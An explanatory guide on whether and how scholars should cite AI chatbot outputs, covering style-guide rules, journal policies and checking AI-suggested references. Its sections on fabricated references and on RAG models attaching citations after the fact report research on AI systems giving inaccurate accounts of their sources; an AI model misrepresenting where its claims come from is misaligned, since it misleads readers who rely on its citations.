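# Citing AI Model Outputs as Sources in Scholarship

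## What a citation does and what an AI output is

A citation is a note in a scholarly text that identifies a source. It usually consists of a short mark at the relevant sentence and a reference entry, in the bibliography or a footnote, that tells readers where to find the source. Scholars cite books, journal articles, datasets, letters, films and court rulings this way. Since late 2022, many of them have also worked with chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, which answer typed requests in fluent prose. An AI output is the text, figure, code or proof that a model returns in response to a prompt.

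Scholars disagree about whether an AI output belongs in a bibliography. The main style guides provide formats for listing one. But some university departments consider this a serious academic error, according to Universität Paderborn's *Handreichung zur Dokumentation und Kennzeichnung von KI-Tools* (2026), a German guide to documenting and labelling the use of AI tools. Much of the disagreement is about what a citation is supposed to do.

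### What citations are for

Citation has at least three functions: verification, credit and provenance (Silvello, 2026, *Data Citation for Large Language Models*). Verification means that readers can check a claim. If an economist writes that unemployment in a region fell to 4% and cites the statistical office's table, a reader who doubts the figure can open the table.

A citation credits the people whose work the author used. When a biologist cites the free statistics package she used to analyze her measurements, its programmers can show the citation to an employer or a funder. But programmers often get no citation. *Best practices in software citation* (Van-Lane, Broekgaarden and colleagues, 2026) cites a hand count of 90 biology articles in which only 31 to 43% of the mentions of software included a formal citation.

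Provenance is the record of where a statement came from and how someone produced it. A biographer who quotes a letter gives the archive, box and folder, so readers know the words come from the letter and not from a later editor's version.

Silvello asks how a model should cite the data behind its answers, which is a different problem from how a person should cite the model. The same three functions of provenance, verification and credit still apply, but a reference to a chat, meaning one recorded exchange of prompts and outputs, serves some better than others. It does fairly well on provenance, since it tells the reader which model produced a sentence and on what day. It does worse on verification, because opening the chat confirms that the model produced the sentence but, unless the answer includes links, doesn't help the reader check whether the sentence is true. It gives almost no credit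 to the people who wrote the texts on which the model trained, because they get no entry. Training absorbs their work into billions of parameters, the numbers inside a model. Some methods can trace an output back to particular training items, but Silvello describes them as computationally demanding and approximate, and they don't produce anything a scholar would recognise as a citation.

### What goes into a chatbot's answer

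A student asks a chatbot why the Irish potato crop failed in 1845, and the answer looks like a short encyclopedia entry. Several things went into that answer, but the student supplied only the prompt, which includes her question and anything else she put into the same chat, such as earlier questions or an uploaded article.

Before the student's prompt, the model receives a system prompt, a set of instructions that the student normally never sees. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that the company's apps start every conversation with one, which gives the model up-to-date information and encourages certain behaviour, such as discussing topics factually. Anthropic changes the wording from time to time. For its current models, it publishes one version of the core text, which applies in some chats with web search turned off, but it does not publish the versions for chats with web search turned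 on. A student who let Claude search the web therefore cannot look up the instructions that helped to shape the answer.

A developer may run several releases under one product name, such as ChatGPT or Claude, so a careful record gives the model version, the particular release that produced the output. Even a version number identifies a model less reliably than it identifies ordinary software. A scientist can archive version 2.1 of an analysis program and anyone can download the same files years later, but a company, as Van-Lane and colleagues point out, can alter a commercial model without changing its name or withdraw it altogether.

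Many chatbots also fetch material as they answer. Mozilla's *You do the math* explains that software around the model gives it access to tools, which may include web search, Wikipedia and a calculator, and that whatever a tool returns goes back to the model as input for the next step. A reader may not be able to tell from the wording alone whether the answer about the potato crop draws on three web pages or none.

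A language model generates text piece by piece. At each step it calculates probabilities for what might come next, and the system adds one of the likelier candidates to the text and repeats the calculation. *The Surprising Power of Next Word Prediction*, an explainer from Georgetown University's CSET, gives the example "Mary had a little", after which "lamb" is very probable. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* uses a more open example, "Instead of turning left, she turned", which could continue with "right", "around" or "back". Because the choice is partly random, the same question can produce different answers. According to OpenAI, the model keeps no copies of the texts it learned from, only parameters that training has adjusted to reflect patterns in them. So when the model produces a sentence without a search, there is normally no page for a footnote to cite.

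### Four acts that share a verb

People use "cite" loosely about AI. In *ChatGPT listed as author on research papers*, a *Nature* news article from January 2023, Stokel-Walker discussed whether to "cite the bot as an author" and later reported a publisher's view that researchers should "cite any use of LLMs in the acknowledgements section" (LLMs are large language models, the models behind chatbots). Naming an AI in the byline claims authorship for it, and mentioning it in the acknowledgements discloses its use, but neither is a citation in the ordinary sense.

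Citing an AI output as a source means using it to support a claim. A student who writes that a water mould destroyed the potato crop and cites a chat is giving that chat as her basis for saying so.

Disclosure tells readers that the author used AI and for what, without offering the output as evidence. "I used ChatGPT to shorten the introduction" is a disclosure. Slides from TU Chemnitz, a German technical university, mark the difference between citing AI and documenting its use as important. Other guidance blurs this distinction. Augusta University's *APA 7th Citation Guide*, which summarises the rules of the American Psychological Association (APA), tells students to cite AI when it had a part in the writing process, which puts a disclosure where readers look for sources.

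Naming an AI as an author gives it a share of the credit for the whole work. Journals generally forbid this because they hold that a model cannot take responsibility for a paper. That rule doesn't settle whether writers should instead cite the AI for the passages it produced. Nogueira and Rein (2024) argue in *The Case For Not Citing Chatbots As Information Sources (Part II)* that they should not. They think such citations do little to promote smart use of AI and could do damage.

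If a chatbot names a journal article on potato blight and a student finds the article, reads it and cites it, her source is the article. The chatbot served as a library catalogue. Her citation may go wrong if she doesn't read the article first. Maricopa Community Colleges' *Generative AI* warns students that AI tools can invent references and can misreport what real works contain. Silvello also points to research in which users put too much trust in answers with citations, even when the citations were random.

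The public dispute began with authorship and moved to references within months. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by late January Stokel-Walker had found four papers and preprints that credited a chatbot as an author, one of them by oversight, according to the journal's editor. That same week H. Holden Thorp, editor-in-chief of the Science journals, announced in *Science* (2023) that the journals would accept neither AI authors nor AI-generated text. *Science* now asks authors to disclose their use of AI, as Van-Lane and colleagues record. In April 2023 APA advised writers to cite the software and not the chat, because readers could not retrieve the chat; JCU Library's *APA (7th Edition) Referencing Guide* preserves the advice. Virtualization Review's *Testing Now* (2023) reported that on 24 May OpenAI announced share links, web addresses where other people can view a saved chat,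 at first for a small group of testers. By 2025 most chatbots had a share button, and the style guides revised their templates to include the chat's address. Montana Tech's *Artificial Intelligence* dates the Modern Language Association (MLA) revision to 13 August and the APA revision to 9 September.

### The argument against citing AI outputs

University guides that tell students not to cite chatbots seldom set out their reasoning in full. Assembled from several of them, it runs like this:

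1. A source is citable only if it is stable, attributable and checkable.
2. AI outputs are not stable, not attributable and not checkable.
3. Therefore scholars cannot cite AI outputs as sources.

The conclusion follows from the premises. The argument is even stronger than it needs to be, because if a source must meet all three conditions, failing one is enough to rule it out. The remaining questions are whether outputs really fail the conditions and whether scholars hold other sources to the same standard. The following sections test each condition separately, so this one explains what the conditions mean.

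A source is stable if readers can still find it in the form in which the author cited it. A reader with a saved copy of an AI output can look up a quotation from it even if nobody can generate the same text again, just as anyone with a recording of a speech from 1963 can still play it. Universität Paderborn's guide argues that readers cannot look up AI texts as they would an ordinary quotation, because each text is close to a one-off and nobody can restore it exactly. That does not follow if a copy exists, and the guide partly concedes this elsewhere by letting students link to a complete chat, provided that the link will last.

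A source is attributable if an identifiable person or body answers for it. TU Chemnitz gives the lack of an author as one reason not to cite AI texts like scholarly sources. Inframethodology's *Why You Can't Cite ChatGPT*, a post on a Copenhagen Business School blog, goes further, arguing that an output is only a prediction of likely words and that no author expresses anything until the writer adopts those words as their own. On this view, there is no source to cite, so omitting a citation cannot be plagiarism. Thorp had taken the opposite view in Science, calling such text "plagiarized from ChatGPT".

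Both positions seem to miss something. If no author stands behind the words, then the writer has taken nothing from anyone, and Thorp's word is the wrong one. But readers may still be misled about who composed the sentences, which the blog post treats rather lightly. Disclosure would correct that without requiring anyone to treat the output as a source. OpenAI is responsible for ChatGPT as a product, which is why APA puts the company's name in the author's place, but it is much less clear whether OpenAI is responsible for a particular sentence about potatoes.

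A source is checkable if a reader can test its claims against evidence, other sources or a proof. TU Darmstadt requires more than this, holding that generative AI tools are not citable sources for factual information as long as they cannot guarantee that the information is correct. Journal articles don't come with that guarantee either, so the rule would exclude them if it were applied evenly.

A better complaint is that an AI output without sources takes a lot of work to check, even if it can be checked in principle. Plagiarism Today's *Why You Can’t Fact-Check AI* (2026) describes a ChatGPT query that returned 500 words containing dozens of claims, some of them very vague. With a properly referenced human text, a fact-checker can start from the sources and see whether the author represented them accurately. Without sources, she has to research every claim separately. Google's "Double Check"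 feature for its Gemini chatbot covered only a fraction of the claims. The complaint is weaker when an answer links to good sources, and it barely applies to a formal proof, which a computer program can check step by step.

Scholars already accept some sources that do not meet all three conditions. A sociologist may quote an interview with a factory manager that nobody recorded. Readers cannot retrieve it, so it is not stable, but APA Style has a category for such material, the personal communication. Jerz's Literacy Weblog's *How do I cite generative AI in MLA style?* notes that teachers already ask students to cite in-person conversations, and that an exchange with a chatbot is somewhat like one in form. APA considered using the personal communication category for chats in 2023 but rejected it because, in wording reproduced by the University of Valley Forge's *APA Format Style Guide*, there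 is "no person communicating". APA's argument is stronger. An unrecorded interview is acceptable because the manager exists, stands behind the statement and could be asked the same question by another researcher, not because it was a conversation.

By contrast, a historian of the English Civil War can cite an unsigned tract of 1642 although no identifiable person answers for it, and everyone who consults the library's copy will find the same text. The historian probably cites it as evidence of what Londoners were reading, in which case it hardly matters whether its accusations are true.

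Web pages are not always stable sources. A health ministry may delete a page of vaccination figures a year after an author cites it. Van-Lane and colleagues consider bare web addresses inadequate in software citations partly for this reason, and they recommend persistent identifiers, such as DOIs, which keep pointing to a document when its address changes. Still, few readers would blame the author for citing the page, because the ministry did publish the figures and other records may confirm them.

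So the first premise is too strict. Opponents of citing AI could weaken it to let a source miss one condition if it does well enough on the others. The interview could then qualify because it has a speaker, despite having no record, and so could the pamphlet, whose text is fixed even though its author is unknown. Opponents would still exclude AI outputs, which they say miss all three conditions. This argument is more plausible than the original but easier to undermine, since a lasting copy of the chat would remove one of the three failures.

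Despite its objections, Universität Paderborn accepts AI outputs as primary sources when AI is itself the object of study, as in a sociology paper on gender stereotypes in generated texts. A sociologist writing such a paper makes claims about the texts and cites them as evidence, as a historian does with a pamphlet.

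## Deciding what the output is being used for

A student might lose marks for citing the sociologist's generated texts as evidence that women prefer certain jobs. The texts would be the same, but the student and the sociologist want to support different claims, so an author has to look at the claim before deciding anything about the output.

For each sentence in a draft that depends on a chat, the author can ask five questions:

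1. Does the sentence state a fact about the world that the author learned from the output? If so, trace the fact to another work and cite that work.
2. Is the sentence about the model, for example about how it answers a certain kind of question? Then cite the output.
3. Did the model produce data, a translation or code for the research? Describe the procedure in the methods section.
4. Does the sentence keep the model's wording, or an idea that came from the output? Quote or paraphrase it, and attribute it to the output.
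5. Did the output only lead the author to a work that she then read? Cite the work and leave the AI out of the bibliography.

More than one answer can be yes, and then the author owes more than one thing.

### One answer, five uses

Suppose a student asks a chatbot when Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin, and it answers, "Fleming discovered penicillin on 3 September 1928, in a spoiled experiment that he had the sense not to throw away. He described it in the *British Journal of Experimental Pathology* in 1929."

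The student writes in her essay that Fleming discovered penicillin on 3 September 1928. A reader who doubts the date will want to know what evidence supports it, perhaps an entry in Fleming's notebook or a colleague's recollection years later. The chat doesn't provide that evidence, so she should cite a work that gives the date and, ideally, the grounds for it.

APA's rule is more permissive than that. According to UBC Library's *Generative AI and ChatGPT*, which summarises APA's blog posts of September 2025, APA suggests citing a specific chat when an author used it to generate "ideas, content and information", which would include a date. A student who cites the chat has followed the rule and been honest about where she got the date, but she has given readers little reason to believe it.

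Suppose instead that a historian studies how popular accounts of penicillin leave out Howard Florey and Ernst Chain, who turned it into a usable drug more than a decade later. She wants to show that chatbots repeat the story of the lone discoverer. The two sentences are her evidence, and no other document could replace them, so she cites the output. But a single output doesn't show how the model usually answers. The next answer to the same question might mention Florey, so to claim that the model usually omits him, she needs many answers and a method for counting them. A reviewer could also object that a question about Fleming invites an answer about Fleming, which is a good reason to print the prompt with the output.

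An economist is building a table of 300 drug discoveries and has a model fill in the date of each, with the answer about Fleming supplying one row. Readers need the model version, the prompt and the number of wrong dates she found when she checked a sample by hand, rather than 300 footnotes. APA asks for a general citation of the tool when an author uses it for methodology, for translation or to create code, tables or figures, and UBC Library advises authors to keep their prompts as data. MLA's 2023 guidance, which the University of Valley Forge's *MLA Format Style Guide* reproduces, instead calls translating words and editing prose "functional uses" and asks writers to acknowledge them in a note or in the text.

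A methods description covers the table as a whole. But if the economist later bases an argument on the exact day in the penicillin row, she is stating a fact about the world and has to trace it to a source, as the student does.

The phrase about a spoiled experiment "that he had the sense not to throw away" is rather good, and the student may want to keep it. If she does, she needs to put it in quotation marks and cite the chat, even if the same sentence also has a footnote citing a biography for the date.

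Ideas are harder to handle than phrases. In an MLA example reproduced in St. Charles Community College's *Citation Guides*, ChatGPT describes the theme of nature in Jane Austen's *Mansfield Park*. The writer paraphrases one point, that the novel's places reflect the morality of the people who live there, and cites the output. That is honest, because the idea isn't hers. But the citation doesn't make this reading more convincing. She would need passages from Austen for that. Critics have long written about *Mansfield Park*, so it is also worth looking for one who has already argued for the point.

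In the last case, the student takes only the mention of the 1929 article from the answer. She finds the article, reads it and cites it. She leaves the chat out of her bibliography, which is consistent with both APA and MLA guidance.

### The APA and MLA rules on AI as a finding tool

APA Style generally does not require writers to cite AI that they used as a search engine. Augusta University describes this as using AI in place of Google or a database. UBC Library adds that the tool should cite its sources and the writer should always verify them.

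APA makes an exception for literature reviews, meta-analyses (which pool the results of many studies) and metasyntheses (which combine qualitative studies). Anyone writing one of these should describe the search strategy, state that they used AI to look for material, and name and cite the tools. The exception makes sense because the search is part of the evidence in these papers, unlike in an essay. A meta-analysis of an antibiotic may reach the wrong conclusion if the search misses four trials with poor results. If the student's search misses a good biography of Fleming, the one she did find still supports the date in her essay just as well.

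APA's citation exemption for AI built into common software, such as Copilot in Microsoft Word, is harder to defend. APA likens these tools to a spellchecker, yet it says a writer who pastes a paragraph into ChatGPT for editing should disclose this and cite the tool. Two writers could therefore get the same edits from similar models, and only one would have to tell readers. Disclosing both uses seems safer, and a journal or university may require it.

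A writer who doesn't need to cite an AI model can still describe how she used it to search. Central Michigan University Libraries (2026) offer a sample acknowledgement in which a student reports asking Microsoft Copilot for relevant literature. The student then used Google Scholar and the library catalogue to check that the sources were real, and checked that the full texts contained what Copilot had suggested. A marker would learn more from this than from a bibliography entry for Copilot.

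The MLA rule covers the sources that an AI tool cites. In the 2023 guidance, a writer asks Bing AI to explain the political unconscious and wants to quote the last sentence of the answer, which links to a page on Oxford Reference. MLA tells her to open that page and treat it as her source, because Bing AI was "merely a research conduit". UPRM's *MLA 9th Edition Style Guide*, from the University of Puerto Rico at Mayagüez, repeats the rule and applies it to AI Overviews, the summaries that Google shows with its search results. MLA counts these as search results and not as a work, so the writer has nothing to cite until she opens one of the links.

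MLA also advises writers who cite an AI summary without consulting its sources to acknowledge those sources in their work. They may treat a source as indirect, as they would when quoting one author from another's book, but only if they know that the AI's information came from it. Research on how models attach citations shows why this is hard to know.

### Finding the work and confirming that it exists

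Tracing a claim to its origin means confirming that the work named in the answer exists, finding the relevant passage in it, comparing that passage with the claim, and citing the work.

*The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (Ozturk and Aydiner, 2026) distinguishes between a model naming a source, the source supporting the claim, and the model having relied on the source. The first two steps deal with the name and the next three with the support. None of the five shows what the model relied on.

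The chatbot gave the student a journal and a year but no title. Searching an index of the journal for Fleming's name turns up "On the antibacterial action of cultures of a penicillium", on pages 226 to 236 of the 1929 volume. She should do this search in a library catalogue or a scholarly database, because models invent references.

In *GHOSTCITE*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) measured how often AI models give invalid references. They asked 13 models for lists of 10, 20 or 30 references in each of 40 fields of computer science and collected about 332,000 references. Their software searched for each title in DBLP (an index of computer science), Google Scholar and the open web, and counted a reference as invalid if no title matched to within roughly a word or two. Half of the references were invalid. The rate was 14% for a DeepSeek model, 22% for Claude Sonnet 4, 51% for GPT-5 and 95% for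 Tencent's Hunyuan. The team checked 400 of the invalid references by hand and confirmed that 392 were invalid.

Those rates are probably not a good guide to chatbots at the end of 2026. The companies released all 13 models between December 2024 and September 2025. Chatbots are also more likely to make things up when asked for 30 references on a whole field than when asked a question about Fleming. Turning on web search made no consistent difference, but the team did this through a third-party service that may not have activated the companies' full search tools.

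The pattern of errors may last longer than the specific rates. The models repeatedly cited famous papers correctly, but the share of invalid references rose from 28% for works supposedly published in 2000 to 99% for 2025, partly because the models' training data ended before the newest papers appeared. A student should be more suspicious of a reference to a recent article on an obscure subject than of a reference to Fleming's.

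Some invalid references reach print. Xu and colleagues used software to check 2.2 million citations from 56,381 papers presented at eight conferences on AI and computer security between 2020 and 2025. Sixteen research assistants then checked the 2,530 citations that the software had flagged and confirmed 739 as invalid, or about one in 3,000 of the total, spread over 604 papers. The share of papers with at least one invalid citation averaged 0.89% from 2020 to 2024 and was 1.61% in 2025. AI writing tools are an obvious possible cause of the rise, but the data can't confirm this, and people were making such errors before ChatGPT existed.

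Finding a title somewhere doesn't confirm that a work exists. Sixteen of the papers cited a well-known article on image recognition, "AugMix", under a title it never had. The team traced the wrong title to the citation button on OpenReview, a site that hosts conference papers. Another reference, to a 2018 article on detecting tampered computer chips, appeared in Google Scholar, but only as a record of other people's citations. The team found no text of the article, and the volume and page numbers didn't fit the journal. A third reference named a paper at a 2021 conference, and the team had to read through the complete proceedings to establish that it didn't exist.

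The student should go to the journal's own table of contents, or follow the DOI if there is one, and check that the author, year, volume and pages match. A missing DOI would be a warning sign for an article from 2024, but it proves little in Fleming's case because an old article may have no DOI in its original printing.

Asking the chatbot whether a reference is real is a poor substitute for looking it up. Xu and colleagues gave each of the 13 models 100 references, half of them valid, and asked it to identify which were valid. On average the models got 38 right, when random guessing would get about 50. Baidu's ERNIE did best with 56, but only because it labelled nearly everything invalid, including 44 of the 50 genuine references. These were the same 2025 models, tested through the same third-party service, so newer chatbots with proper search may well do better, but the library catalogue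 is still quicker and more reliable.

### Opening the work and comparing it with the claim

Many authors stop checking once they know that a work exists. In a survey by Xu and colleagues, 13 of 75 researchers who used AI admitted to citing AI-suggested papers without reading them. People tend to report their own habits generously, so the real share may be higher. The team recommends reading at least the abstract. That would catch a paper on the wrong subject, but an abstract rarely contains the specific detail that the citing sentence depends on.

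Fleming's article passes the first two steps easily. In it, the student finds his description of culture plates he had set aside on the laboratory bench, and of a mould that had contaminated one of them and was dissolving the bacteria around it. Fleming doesn't say what day he noticed this, so the article supports the story of the spoiled experiment but not the date.

This is easy to miss because nothing about the reference is false. The chatbot's answer was also accurate on this point, since it offered the article only as the place where Fleming described his discovery. The error would have been the student's, for putting the article in a footnote after "3 September 1928". The lack of support for the date matters because some popular accounts give 28 September. She needs another source for the day, such as a biography that draws on Fleming's papers, and will probably end up with two citations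 in one sentence.

Checking a passage against a claim takes more than finding the same words or numbers in both. A leaflet that gives a maximum of 4 grams of paracetamol a day for adults does not support an answer about children, although a search for "4 grams" would find it. A historian who writes that Fleming "probably" returned from holiday on a certain day does not support a sentence that omits "probably".

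Even a citation that passes this comparison may give a false impression of where the chatbot's answer came from. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) studied retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system fetches documents and a model answers from them. They call a citation correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful if the document also helped cause the statement.

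In their example, a model answers "Berlin" when asked for the capital of Germany. One of its documents states that Berlin is the capital, and another that it has the best nightlife. If the model uses the first document to answer and cites it, the citation is faithful. If the model already had the answer from its training and then picked the first document because it matched, the citation is correct but not faithful. The reader sees the same footnote in both cases. The model might also cite the nightlife document merely because it contains the word "Berlin". A reader can catch only this last mistake by opening the source.

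To find out whether models pick citations after the fact, researchers tested Command R+, which Cohere built for answering from documents, on real users' questions that Wikipedia can answer. The model answered each question from five passages, with citations. The researchers then took a short phrase that it had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of a different passage and asked again. The phrase alone supports no claim, so a model that cites passages for their content should ignore it. Command R+ cited the altered passage for the phrase in 12% of cases when the passage was random, 57% when the model had identified it as relevant but had not cited it, and 55% when the model had cited it for something else.

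The paper's abstract presents this as up to 57% of citations lacking faithfulness, and Ozturk and Aydiner repeat that claim. But 57% is how often the added phrase misled one model in one version of the test, not the share of ordinary citations that the model chose after the fact, which could be higher or lower. Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is limited and call for tests on more models and data. They also had to assume that adding the phrase did not change how the model arrived at its answer.

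A later test found much lower rates. In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) used a smaller open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and pasted four words from its answer into a relevant passage that it had not cited. They found that, in this version of the test, the model would essentially never have cited the passage without the added words. With them, it cited the passage in 14% of cases on questions from the collection Wallat's team had used, and in 2.9% of cases on a collection drawn from ordinary web pages. Three versions of the model that developers had trained further by rewarding correct answers did no better.

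In one case, the model correctly said that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then pasted "Heath Ledger plays the" into a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, although the article about Ledger was still available. Khan and Bhuyan point out that this apparent failure may be the model following instructions to answer from the passages, since the summary now contains the pasted words.

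For most purposes, a scholar needn't worry much about whether a chatbot's answer actually came from the source it cites. When the student cites a biography for the date, she is telling readers that the biography supports it, and she has checked. It makes no difference to them whether the chatbot used the biography or found it afterwards. Faithfulness does matter to anyone who wants to know how the answer came about, such as a researcher studying the model. It also matters to a writer who wants to use MLA's indirect source option, because she must know that the AI's information came from the source it cites. Neither a link nor a matching passage shows that. She can avoid the problem by clicking through and citing the page directly.

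### Acting on the comparison

Software can do some of the comparing. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) describes an interface that splits a chatbot's answer and its source papers into single claims and links the ones that match. The interface shows the user which claims in the answer have no match and which relevant claims from the papers the answer left out. In tests on two existing collections, its method of extracting claims recovered 62% of the listed claims in one and 88% in the other, so a claim without a match may still have support in the papers.

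Twenty-six researchers at NASA each edited two AI-written drafts of about 300 words on Mars exploration, one with PaperTrail and one with a plainer interface that linked sentences to passages in the sources. On a seven-point scale, their trust in the model averaged 3.68 with PaperTrail and 4.22 with the plainer interface. Yet they kept about as much of the AI's text. On a measure where 1 means no changes, they averaged 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 with the plainer interface, a difference that could easily be chance. They also found PaperTrail harder to use.

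Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest that learning a new interface in a task of about 20 minutes left people with little energy for rewriting. That is plausible, but their measure counts changed words rather than corrected errors. A researcher who checks every sentence and finds nothing to change gets the same score as one who never checked. Someone who corrects the size of a Mars crew from 50 to 36 fixes a serious mistake but changes only one word. The study shows that lower trust didn't lead to more rewriting, but not that the participants left errors in place.

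The comparison should end in a decision about the sentence rather than a vague feeling of doubt. If the passage supports the sentence, the student keeps it and cites the work. If not, she changes the sentence to fit the passage, looks for a better source, or deletes the sentence.

A writer should cite the work she read. If she read a biography that quotes Fleming's notebook, she cites the biography and can mention that it quotes the notebook. How far back she should trace the source depends on her purpose. An undergraduate essay can rely on a good biography, but a historian who wants to dispute the date would have to see the notebook.

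### When no source turns up

A fake reference doesn't make the claim false. A model may give the right date but cite an invented article for it, so the next step is to search for the claim itself, without the chatbot, in a reference book or a specialist database. A librarian may also be able to find a work that ordinary searches miss. Xu and colleagues suspected that some of their untraceable references were to internal or restricted papers. Such a paper may be real, but an author who can't read it can't check her claim against it and shouldn't cite it as though she had.

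Some claims need no source because the author can check them directly. If a chatbot says that 3 September 1928 was a Monday, the author can look at a calendar. The same goes for a sum, a piece of code that the author can run or, on a much larger scale, a machine-checked proof.

The remaining case is a claim that matters to the argument, that the author can't work out herself and that no other work seems to support. Adding "According to ChatGPT" makes the sentence true, but only as a statement about ChatGPT's output. That is useful to a historian who studies chatbots, but not to a reader who wants to know about penicillin. Citing the chat in a footnote has the same problem and is less candid, because many readers will assume the footnote supports the claim without checking it.

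Usually the author can make a slightly weaker claim and support it properly. If the student had found no reliable work that gave the exact date, she could have written that Fleming discovered penicillin in 1928 and cited any good history of medicine, with little loss to her essay.

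## What journals and universities allow

An author with a good reason to cite an output may still have to leave it out because the editor or instructor won't accept it. The historian who studies chatbots' accounts of penicillin, for example, can cite the model's answer only if the journal she submits to allows it.

A journal's AI policy may cover authorship, disclosure and sources. A researcher can't infer from a rule on authorship or disclosure whether the reference list may include a chat. For example, a journal that lets researchers draft whole paragraphs with ChatGPT may still reject it as a source.

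A researcher should check both the journal's reference instructions and its AI policy, since the answer may appear in only one of them, and note the date of any rule she finds. If neither covers AI outputs as sources, she can email the editor the sentence that cites the output, the output itself and her proposed reference entry. If she asks only whether the journal allows AI, the editor will probably answer about disclosure rather than citation.

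### Medical journals and the ICMJE rule

Many medical journals follow the recommendations of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE). The update that ICMJE (2026) announced in January added Section V, on AI in publishing.

ICMJE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*, a list of principles, says that authors should not "list or cite" AI as an author and that people remain responsible for "citing appropriate sources" when they use AI-generated content. A historian who read no further might conclude that she could cite a chat as long as she didn't name the chatbot as its author.

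ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors* retains a sentence from before the update: "Referencing AI-generated material as the primary source is not acceptable." The same sentence appears in the advice on reference lists in ICMJE's *Preparing a Manuscript for Submission to a Medical Journal*. In a note on an annotated copy of the update, ICMJE (2026) explains that it repeats some guidance because some readers open only the sections they need. However, it did not repeat this sentence in the opening list of principles, so someone who reads only that list would miss the rule.

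The committee doesn't define "the primary source". Historians use the term for original evidence, such as a letter or a pamphlet. The committee probably means that an AI output can't be the source a claim relies on, because the sentence follows a request for "direct references to original research sources whenever possible" in the advice on reference lists. That clearly rules out citing a chat for the date of Fleming's discovery.

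ICMJE's rule is less clear for the historian, whose claim is about the chatbot. Universität Paderborn uses the same term but seems to have the opposite rule, accepting AI outputs as primary sources when AI is the object of study. ICMJE presumably doesn't want to stop research on chatbots, because it tells authors who used AI to conduct a study to report the tool, the version and the prompts in the methods section. In a medical journal, she would probably do best to treat the outputs as data, describe in the methods how she collected them, print them in the results or a supplement, and leave them out of the numbered references. She should check this with the editor before she submits.

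A researcher can't get around a rule against citing AI output by calling the chat a personal communication. ICMJE discourages citing personal communications unless they provide essential information that no public source has. It also asks for the person's name and, for scientific articles, the source's written permission and confirmation of accuracy. A chatbot can generate a sentence granting permission, but no person would have confirmed that the information is accurate.

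The ban on citing AI "as an author" appears again in ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*. An entry that begins with "ChatGPT" seems to break it, but one that begins with "OpenAI", as APA prefers, arguably doesn't, because OpenAI is a company. If the author's claim rests on the output, though, the rule on primary sources excludes both entries. *Use of Artificial Intelligence*, from the Philippine ear, nose and throat journal PJOHNS, is more explicit. It tells authors not to cite references that list AI as an author, because AI can't be responsible for the work. The journal doesn't accept AI in the byline for the same reason.

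Disclosure follows separate rules. ICMJE asks authors to describe their use of AI in both the cover letter and the manuscript. Help with writing goes in the acknowledgments, and use for data collection, analysis or figures goes in the methods. Editors may treat a failure to disclose as misconduct in some circumstances. The historian could therefore have to describe the same chatbot in the cover letter, methods and acknowledgments without listing it in the references.

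### Science and the JAMA Network

The *Science* journals banned AI-generated text in January 2023 but lifted the ban on 16 November, according to Times Higher Education's *Science journals overturn ban on ChatGPT-authored papers* (2023). Authors could now use AI to help write a paper if they said so in the cover letter and the acknowledgments, and gave the full prompt, the tool and its version. But the journals would not accept cited sources that AI tools had authored "in whole or in part".

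Brandeis Library's *Citing Generative AI* summarises the rule similarly. It also warns that such policies may change and advises authors to check with the journal. This is good advice, because the rule dates from 2023 and replaced one that was less than a year old.

The more sensible reading of "in part" is that the rule covers works that credit an AI as an author and works that an AI wrote outright. Taken literally, the phrase would cover much more. If a chemist used ChatGPT to draft two paragraphs of a paper, disclosed this, and published the paper in *Science*, the next chemist to write for *Science* couldn't cite it. The editors can't have intended that, and they couldn't enforce it, because they can't know how each cited work was drafted. Both readings cover a chat and a proof written by AI.

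Brandeis Library's summary of *Nature*'s rules doesn't include a ban on citing AI outputs as sources. *Nature* prohibits listing an AI as an author and requires researchers to document their use of one, normally in the methods section. Someone who wants to cite an output there would have to ask the journal.

The JAMA Network, which publishes *JAMA* and a group of specialist medical journals, announced updated guidance on 10 August 2026, according to Editage's *2026 AI Guidelines from JAMA* (2026). Under the new rules, authors must not use AI to generate or format their references, according to RheumNow's *Updated Guidance for Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Publications* (2026). This rule covers how authors compile a bibliography, and the editors introduced it because they keep receiving manuscripts with references to papers that don't exist. An author who types an entry for a chat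 by hand hasn't broken it, but she would probably still have trouble, because *JAMA* is an ICMJE member journal and its editors are likely to apply the committee's rule on primary sources.

JAMA Network journals have stricter disclosure rules than APA, which usually doesn't require writers to mention a chatbot they used only to find literature. JAMA Network authors must disclose this use in the acknowledgments, with the software's name, version and manufacturer, the dates of use, and a description of what it did. They must also confirm that they take responsibility for the content. The same rule covers translation and help with preparing the manuscript, but not grammar and spelling checks.

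The JAMA Network no longer lets authors use AI to draft opinion pieces, letters to the editor, online comments or replies to reviewers, even if they disclose it. RheumNow reports that editors had seen a surge of opinion pieces and letters, often from people with no expertise in the topic. NISO's *JAMA Network Releases Updated AI Guidance for Authors* (2026) quotes the network as also holding authors responsible for all their content, "whether AI generated or assisted or produced solely by humans".

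### Other publishers

Outside medicine, many editors follow the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals and publishers. COPE's statement on AI tools, which dates from 2023 according to University of Texas Libraries, concerns who can be listed as an author.

The Colombian social work journal *Prospectiva* cites COPE in refusing AI authors. Its *Artificial Intelligence Generated Content* argues that AI tools can't begin original research without human direction, can't be accountable for published work, and can't legally hold copyright. Authors who used such a tool for any part of a manuscript must describe that use in detail.

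These are good reasons not to list ChatGPT as an author, but some of the same reasons would rule out the unsigned pamphlet of 1642 if editors applied them to sources. Authors therefore shouldn't read COPE's position as a ban on citing AI outputs. Whether a lack of accountability is a good reason to reject a source is a separate question.

Elsevier, one of the largest scientific publishers, asks authors to include a separate declaration on generative AI in their manuscripts, according to *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (2026). This is also a disclosure rule, and an author can comply with it without knowing whether a particular Elsevier journal would accept a chat in the references.

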